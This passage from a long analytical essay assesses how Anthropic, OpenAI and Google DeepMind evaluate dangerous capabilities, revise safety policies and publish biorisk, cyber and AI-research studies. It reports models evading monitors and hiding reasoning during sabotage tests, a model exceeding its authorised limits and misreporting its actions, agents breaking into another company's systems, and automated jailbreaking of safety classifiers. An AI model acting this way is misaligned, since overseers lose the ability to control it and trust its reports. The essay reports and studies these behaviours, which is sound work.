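Karnofsky answered that the policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew the leadership had publicly declared a goal, and missing it would be embarrassing and might affect performance reviews. The threat of a pause, he said, had never been the main reason. He thought a new policy could work the same way. He expected that a unilateral pause would, in the politics of early 2026, make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals. On broken promises, he said he had always expected major revisions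 and had seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky's own statements had been consistent, but said other employees had told him something quite different.

Karnofsky's reply is strongest on the classifiers, which by his account staff built without the threat of a pause, and weaker on the incentives. A company tempted to decide a question in its own favour can lower the stakes or let somebody else decide, and Anthropic mostly lowered the stakes. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research institute GovAI, objected that the company would still be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky said that outside review was too untested to promise except for extremely capable models. Suitable reviewers are scarce because many people who understand the subject have friends at Anthropic, and its employees could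 become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite but became more favourable as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place, but they expected the change to make the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that competitors would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

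They also noticed that the rewrite had removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. Version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in that field in 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team works on software vulnerabilities anyway, so at least one danger gets plenty of research without being on the policy's list. But cybersecurity has paying customers, and other unlisted dangers may get less research.

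### What replaced the old rules

Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it promises to carry out regardless of its competitors, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. The latest version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. A narrow form of the old promise remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

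Staff no longer have to show that each model is below a threshold to avoid a pause. They have these regular duties instead:

| Duty | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Risk report on all public models and some internal ones | Every three to six months |
| Separate analysis of one model's risks | When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
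| Outside review of a risk report | When the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and redactions hide important evidence, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |
| Outside check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | About once a year |
| Report to the board on possible breaches | Every three months |

Anthropic also still publishes system cards, and it handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. As written, the new reporting cycle requires at least as much work as the one it replaced.

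One advantage of the new cycle for researchers is that risk reports don't follow the launch calendar. Since July, a report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff could write more thoroughly without squeezing in last-minute developments. Karnofsky also expects the reports to be more honest, because they need only describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and no longer have to prove the company met a standard.

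Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Its chapter on misaligned models takes up more than 65 pages and consists mainly of eight numbered claims, nearly all of them that some danger is unlikely, low or under control, followed by a section on the argument's limits. The chapter may describe low risk accurately, but it is organised as a defence of that conclusion, the approach that failed with the Nimrod. The claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, where readers would look for evidence about unlisted dangers, gets about two pages.

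The policy's other new element is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) says it may change the goals but will try not to lower them simply because it can't meet them. Its record on these goals up to October 2026 gives some evidence of which kinds of work continue without a firm obligation.

Staff met one of the most research-like goals three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the goal as finding better jailbreaks for the biological weapons classifiers than all the outsiders in the company's bounty programme combined. Staff built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of classifier. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, and it took a day or two, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is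 threat research in the sense that it produced a better way to measure a known danger, and a published deadline seems to have encouraged it.

Anthropic delayed some of its more speculative work to free resources for ordinary security improvements. It had planned "moonshot" projects on extreme security, including a small trial of how its researchers would work on isolated networks. In May it moved the first deadline from the middle of that month to the end of September. It expected the ordinary improvements to do more for safety, and the change addressed the neglect that Karnofsky had complained about. It later said it had broadly achieved what it set out to do, though it had put little work into physical security.

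In another case, flexibility saved effort. Anthropic had promised to check samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so staff stopped running it routinely. A strict policy might have made them continue for years. But Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended, and it retired the whole goal while it considered a replacement. That left the roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, and Anthropic faced no penalty beyond having to disclose this.

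The goals that remained in October covered security, monitoring, investigations of attacks and policy proposals, but not the search for new threat models. Williams and Freund had suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which would have come much closer to protecting people's time. The policy makes an officer responsible for ensuring that its implementation gets enough resources, but it doesn't define how much is enough or reserve any for open-ended research.

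### The first big threshold under the new rules

Karnofsky's theory predicts that if staff avoided a finding because its consequences were too severe, they should reach it more readily once those consequences ease. A test came nine months after the rewrite, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It evolved from an earlier one that, according to Karnofsky, would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy.

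Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the announcement to a securities filing of 10 November 2026. Anthropic based the finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. A company under the old rules would have had good reason to wait for firmer evidence, and Anthropic's early declaration is the kind of candour that Karnofsky hoped for.

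But Anthropic had other reasons to be candid. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue over risks that a company fails to disclose. METR, whose staff had seen the unredacted evidence, had just published its own view of how close the threshold was. Anthropic had also revised the definition twice since February, so its staff clearly still had to argue about where the threshold lay.

Critics think the episode shows that the threshold now has little effect. Meeting it commits Anthropic to a list of measures, many of them already on the roadmap, and to outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. The company had already started giving METR access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding when it filed, and didn't say which future models it had in mind.

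On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development but called halting it infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost to itself. By 5 December the pause had lasted less than a week, and it covered releases but not development.

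If it lasts, staff should have fewer launches to prepare for, and outsiders may learn whether research then picks up. The comparison will be imperfect because staff will still have to produce risk reports, as well as analyses of any internal model that poses much greater risks than the ones Anthropic has already described.

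## What science have the teams published, and what is it worth?

All three developers publish studies of how to measure dangerous abilities. These studies are the best public evidence that their assessment teams do research, but counting them doesn't show which contain discoveries and which only report test results. To judge a study, it helps to ask whether its method was new, whether outsiders reused the method or repeated the study, whether the result changed a threshold or a release, and whether it revealed a danger the company hadn't already listed. A study that reveals no new danger can still be good threat research if it measures a known one better.

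### From planning a weapon to working in a laboratory

The teams' longest series of studies is on biological weapons. An early one, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested whether GPT-4 helps people plan an attack. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a weapon. Outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

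On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift", or improvement, and that the differences were not statistically significant.

That conclusion depends partly on a statistical correction. OpenAI compared many scores, and a few large differences would probably appear by chance, so it demanded stronger evidence for each one. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at that score. The correction reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is the more serious mistake in a safety test, as OpenAI itself pointed out. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. The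 students also used the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, so their result may understate how much the model could help a novice.

The finding soon went out of date. By June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High threshold for biology, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic continued its own planning experiments with stronger models. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write plans. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025, but it doesn't say how much the planning trials counted in that decision.

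Making a weapon takes much more than a good plan. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and basic procedures. Those who used Claude did not do measurably better than those with only the internet, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists usually learn from one another, might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. It then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

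*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly reports that trial. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts with money from both sponsors, and the paper's acknowledgements list four Anthropic employees. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a real laboratory, with safety training but no lessons in technique. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central ones were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

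Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering people or more than doubling their chances. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

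The partial results mildly favour AI. People who had it succeeded in growing cells more often (69 percent against 55) and about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

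The trial also helped explain why people failed. People with AI ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Anthropic's hint about tacit knowledge was half right, since novices found it easier than expected to grow cells but much harder to do the other two central tasks.

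These results surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved notably closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

By contrast, in another trial from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices did biology problems on a computer, and those with AI did far better. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two trials the most rigorous attempts yet to assess this risk empirically. Together, the trials suggest that tests on a computer overstate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

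### What an attacker could add to an open model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards after release. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Developers of other recent open models had estimated the danger by checking how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little help in predicting what an attacker could turn it into.

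In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser and a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

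The biology version improved substantially but still scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by one point. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with a browser. The hacking version barely improved. No model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints, and most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too early.

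According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's researchers didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so gpt-oss may look more dangerous by comparison than it was. That error is on the cautious side, but small training sets and simple tools could have led them to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking important.

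The study also shows how research turns into launch work. One of its automated tests covers the same five stages as the 2024 study of GPT-4, with a model grading the answers. For a new test, TroubleshootingBench, biologists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that aren't available online, then introduced mistakes for the model to diagnose. Twelve experts took the test, and OpenAI made the 80th percentile of their scores its warning level for models.

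### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

Phuong and colleagues reported Google DeepMind's early work on cyber risk in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their tests, which Phuong described in the talk on elicitation, included exercises in simulated networks and forecasts of how AI would affect real attacks. The company published its Frontier Safety Framework two months later. The tests may have shaped the framework's first thresholds, although the order of events doesn't prove it.

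A year later, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked which parts of a cyberattack would become easier with AI. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack types. They then used incident data and expert interviews to identify the stages that took attackers the most time and skill. To test those stages, they obtained 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a security company.

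Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks, including one of the twelve hardest. It succeeded in 40 percent of tasks on avoiding detection, but in only about 6 percent of those on exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model would not give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also concluded that evaluators had focused on software flaws and neglected other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a system after breaking in.

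The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The researchers tested one model from Google's faster, cheaper line, and they suggest it did well at evasion partly because those tasks required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Their framework is about attackers' costs, but most of the published results are percentages of tasks solved, which don't show how much money or time an attacker would save. The scores are also old, and eighteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

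OpenAI built a test of AI research, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a set of data. From 5,673 contests, the researchers selected 75 that resembled modern machine-learning work. An AI agent had 24 hours for each contest and won a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough against the original human competitors. The best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9 percent of the contests.

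The experiments on elicitation are probably more useful today than that score. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of contests with one scaffold, 4.4 percent with another and 0.8 percent with a third. A hurried tester who chose the wrong scaffold would have rated the same model at less than a tenth of its demonstrated ability. Extra attempts also mattered. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* trial runs, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

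1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds once in eight runs has a 12.5 percent chance with one attempt and a 50 percent chance with four. Across all the contests, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9 percent with one attempt to 34.1 percent with eight.

Kaggle supplies a clear question, clean data and a fixed scoring method, whereas finding the right question is often the hard part of real research. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a rival test, adds that MLE-bench's emphasis on managing data and formatting entries may draw attention away from an agent's understanding of machine learning. OpenAI's later *PaperBench* (2025) comes closer to research because agents must reproduce published AI papers from scratch. Original authors helped check the marking schemes.

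### How the studies score

| Study | New method | What outsiders can reuse | Effect on a threshold or release | Unlisted danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 study | Largest trial of its kind at the time | The design, but not the tasks or marking scheme | None reported | No |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Longer version of earlier designs | The general design | Probably contributed to safeguards for Opus 4 | No |
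| Hong and colleagues | Largest and longest laboratory trial of its kind | The design, statistical plan and analysis code | None reported | No |
| Wallace and colleagues | Retraining a model as an attacker would before releasing it | The general method, but not the retrained models | Contributed to the release of gpt-oss | No |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Choosing tests from records of real attacks | The framework, but not the challenges | None reported | Neglected stages of a listed danger |
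| Chan and colleagues | Large set of contests with human rankings | The benchmark's code, but not the software for running agents at scale | None reported | No |

The last column partly supports the critics. These studies measured dangers the companies already knew about, and only Rodriguez and colleagues pointed to something evaluators had largely overlooked. But a study selected for its measurement method is unlikely to be the first to identify a new danger, so the column would show more new dangers if the sample included more exploratory work.

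Two studies affected releases. Anthropic's results helped to justify stricter safeguards, while those of Wallace and colleagues helped to justify releasing gpt-oss. A study that clears a model can be as valuable as one that stops it, if a bad result would have changed the decision. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a High model, so a bad result should have mattered, but gpt-oss didn't reach High, so that requirement wasn't tested.

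MLE-bench has the clearest record of reuse by outside researchers. *AutoMLGen* (2025) describes it as the usual way to evaluate AI agents on machine-learning engineering, and *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) discusses its design at length. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports results on a small, cheaper part of PaperBench that checks an agent's code without running it.

OpenAI built MLE-bench partly to warn of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but competing on this popular test also helps designers build better agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that agents able to do such research could outpace people's ability to understand the consequences, but they released the benchmark's code to encourage work on measuring the risk. Publishing the tasks from biological tests could help an attacker, so outsiders can most easily check the studies with the least dangerous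 details.

None of these studies is known to have changed a capability threshold. OpenAI hoped that its 2024 study would lead to a "tripwire" for biological risk, but found that nobody knew how much extra help would be dangerous. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for the safety frameworks of all three developers. But when Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met in November 2026, it relied on broader trends.

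### Who did the work

Author lists help a little in judging whether the staff who prepare a company's launches had time to do research, which the company's name on a study doesn't show. The GPT-4 study and MLE-bench share four authors, including Madry, the Preparedness team's first head, which suggests a group with a continuing research programme. Giulio Starace, another MLE-bench author, was later the first author of PaperBench.

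None of the five people who wrote the gpt-oss study worked on either earlier paper. They thank one colleague for designing the hacking tests, another for running evaluations, and David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's launch reports until he resigned, for his feedback. The study therefore seems to combine work by launch staff and by researchers from elsewhere in the company, although its authors list their affiliation only as OpenAI.

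Google DeepMind's two cyber studies also share authors. Matthew Rahtz and Alex Kaskasoli worked on both, and the 2025 paper's acknowledgements include "the larger Frontier Safety team". The researchers also used data from Google's threat-intelligence group and security staff's judgements about past attacks. A small assessment team could hardly have assembled the study's 12,000 cases alone.

The laboratory trial was mostly the work of outsiders. Ten of its twelve authors list only Active Site as their affiliation, and none lists an AI developer. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with its design and operation. The industry body that helped pay for it had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Dillon Leet, one of the Anthropic employees thanked in the paper, was an author of OpenAI's GPT-4 study two years earlier,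 so some expertise evidently moves between companies. The developers deserve part of the credit, but the trial doesn't show that their launch staff had months available for such work.

### Papers and launches

Counting only the studies discussed here, research output held steady from 2024 to 2025 while OpenAI's launches increased. OpenAI published two studies in each year, and Google DeepMind produced one of the cyber studies in each. OpenAI's flagship launches rose from at least two in 2024 (GPT-4o and o1) to five in 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI listed six releases with published Preparedness findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. These came out in less than ten months, during which OpenAI published only one of its four studies, MLE-bench.

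This is very weak evidence for or against displacement. The sample covers only prominent studies and omits most of what the teams published, including nearly all the articles on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team page. A study can also appear long after the work began, and a team of four took more than a year to set up and run the laboratory trial. Even a complete count would give a major trial and a short blog post equal weight.

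Some important work never becomes a paper. Anthropic reported in a roadmap update that its automated search for jailbreaks had outperformed its bounty hunters, and OpenAI announced Astra's Critical cyber rating in a system card. If the teams publish fewer papers, they may be doing less research or just reporting it elsewhere.

### Publication is selective

Developers choose what to publish, and they have reasons to prefer results that make their models look safe or their staff look expert. They also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a good account of how to misuse a model could help someone do it. When a developer withholds a result, outsiders usually can't tell why.

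Some of the published studies are unflattering to the companies behind them. OpenAI included a footnote that weakens its own conclusion about GPT-4. Wallace and colleagues reported a disappointing result for a possible safeguard: gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in its early training. Anthropic published evidence that its best model helped people plan a biological attack.

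A company's choice of which results to publish may exaggerate danger as well as hide it, because alarming results can help the company by showing that its models are powerful. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that Claude had designed working proteins for laboratory use. The company presented this as scientific progress, but skill in biology is also what its risk assessors worry about.

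A better safeguard is to commit to a study before anyone knows the answer. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it started and their statistical plan before they knew which group each result came from. They still made changes, such as lowering the amount of virus that counted as success, but readers can see what changed and when. Developers could register their larger internal studies in the same way, keeping the dangerous details sealed if necessary.

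### Many safety tests measure general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argued that developers can pass off ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. To find out which tests allow this, they collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including mathematics and reading comprehension. They standardised the scores in a table, *B*, and found the direction *PC*₁ along which the models differed most. The general ability of model *i* is then

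score*ᵢ* = (*B* · *PC*₁)*ᵢ*.

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by general ability with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation was 82 percent for a test of moral knowledge and 81 percent for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on two mathematics exams for American university applicants correlate with each other about as strongly. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable, and results on several bias tests had little correlation with ability.

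The critique applies less directly to dangerous-capability evaluations, because their purpose is to measure ability. If a more capable model is better at planning a biological attack, a good test should show that. Reporting a high score would be safetywashing only if someone called it an improvement in safety.

A milder version of the objection is still reasonable. If a biology test ranks models in nearly the same order as a mathematics exam, the team could have learned much the same from the exam and spent its time on something else. Wallace and colleagues provide a little evidence for this, since the two models that scored similarly on biology also had similar general scores. But their tests weren't interchangeable, because the retrained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on written questions about biological threats and fell short of it on finding errors in laboratory protocols. The laboratory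 trial is a stronger reason to keep specialised studies, because general scores would not have shown that novices struggled to turn a model's knowledge into results.

### Benchmarks wear out and trials arrive late

Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight companies' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They found that models had rapidly reached the top of all publicly described benchmarks. Within a year, Claude went from below expert level on a virology test to well above it.

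A benchmark is most useful for ruling out danger while models still do badly on it. After that, a high score is ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. Even so, a benchmark that models do badly on for a year can give a developer time to build safeguards, and a later rise in scores is a warning. But the team has to keep replacing tests for the same danger, which leaves less time to look for new dangers.

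Human trials produce better evidence but take too long. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial explained in a post for METR (2026) that a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic alone had released three more flagship models.

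Some findings from a slow trial remain useful after the models it tested are outdated. Researchers had disagreed about how well novices do without AI. They now have a rough answer, and later trials can measure newer models against that baseline. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. The organiser thought money was a smaller obstacle than finding capable people to run such studies. The post suggests running trials every six months, separately from launches, to check whether the quick tests are still informative.

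That schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, and if the risk is tolerable until the next results arrive. For an open-weight model like gpt-oss, a trial that finished six months after release would come too late to change anything.

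## What have the assessments caught, and what have they missed?

A company can publish good research and still release a dangerous model, so its response to test results and the events that surprised it are more direct evidence than its papers. In August and September 2026, OpenAI slowed one model and cancelled the launch of another after testing them. In July, its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

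A missed danger supports the critics only if required tests and documents kept staff from noticing or studying it. A danger may also go unaddressed because nobody knows how to measure it, the people who notice it can't stop the work, or ordinary computer security fails. Extra research time would help most with measurement, but would do little for a team whose warnings nobody acts on.

### How a danger gets on OpenAI's list

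Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The company must be able to describe a plausible path from an AI model to the harm, and to measure abilities that closely correspond to it. The harm must be on the catastrophic scale the framework covers. It must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it on the same scale and at the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

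A researcher who wants OpenAI to track a severe danger that is hard to measure can therefore work on building a way to measure it. But OpenAI would have to change its criteria before it could track a harm that builds up slowly and that society could still correct, however good the evidence.

Dangers that fall short can become research categories. The 2025 framework has five.

| Research category | What the model could do | OpenAI's planned response |
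|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of harmful actions without a person directing it | Write a Safeguards Report on misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in a test than in real use | Find elicitation that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown | Make it a tracked category |
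| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its monitors or sabotage protections | Show that the safeguards would hold if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create such a weapon undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI names a move to the tracked list as its planned response for only one of the five abilities, autonomous replication. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of all five and considers whether the evidence justifies a change. Without such a change, most of these abilities affect a launch only indirectly. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, for instance, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would withstand any ability the model has to undermine them. The framework has no comparable requirement for a model that stays below every tracked threshold.

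OpenAI has also moved some dangers off its tracked list. Its 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" as a whole, but the revision kept only self-improvement because OpenAI thought the threat models for the other parts were too immature. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons off the list because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Without access to that knowledge, the company can't fully study the danger alone, even if its assessors have more time.

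OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems required society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported mixed reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies might lower the priority of a risk just as their models approached it. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before a release.

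OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion reduced the work its teams do before a launch, so people who think those teams are overloaded have some reason to welcome it. OpenAI says it still studies how its models persuade people and affect them emotionally. But there is no longer a threshold for the results of that research, and a worrying result would not by itself require the company to delay anything.

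### Slowing Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. It had run its latest evaluations over the previous few days and had also obtained expert assessments. It announced the finding the next day and began tightening security around the model.

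OpenAI therefore acted on a suspicion and confirmed the rating only on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

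Staff built the new version of ExploitBench because a launch was coming, and it is threat research in the sense that it measures a known danger better. It supports the argument that launches and research help each other. It also shows why the work never ends, since the old test was no longer informative when it was most needed.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the suspicion. The company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it has not given an original launch date in its statements, so outsiders can't calculate how long the assessment delayed the release. Separately, around the same time, OpenAI paused some training on its newest models for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

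The finding still came at a commercially damaging time for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company determined to ignore its assessors would be unlikely to say "cannot rule out" at such a time. But OpenAI's leaders had also just been through an embarrassing security failure, which may have made them unusually willing to listen.

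OpenAI signs its statements as a company and calls the work "our preparedness evaluation" without naming a team, so nobody outside the company knows who made the finding. This matters because the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company denies.

The episode also showed that OpenAI's preparation was unfinished. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described a broader approach as future work. The theory of displacement would predict this delay, because standards for Critical models were important but no launch depended on them until suddenly one did. The standards were also difficult to write, and OpenAI may have expected to have more time.

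OpenAI released Astra despite one alarming result. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it acts, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Reading the chain of thought was one of the company's main new defences against a repeat of what happened in July. OpenAI pointed out that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall, and promised to keep investigating. The company deserves credit for including this finding in the short safety summary it published at launch. But undermining safeguards is still a research category, so OpenAI had no specific threshold for judging the finding.

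### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its successor. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision after internal tests raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and accurately reported what it had done. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, who said the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of these behaviours. These details don't show which team ran the tests or who had the final say.

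Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed" before the decision and that people expected this one to be much better at working without human help. Exceeding its permissions is a particularly serious fault in such a model.

Neither fault is a tracked danger. But because Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI needed evidence that a similar model would not cause harm by acting against instructions. Tests of whether the model stayed within its limits were probably part of the required launch work. If so, routine testing caught the problem, and the company acted on it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the model, since few customers want an agent that misreports what it did. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of the assessors' authority than the slowing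 of Astra, a model that customers would have been glad to have.

### A break-in during a test

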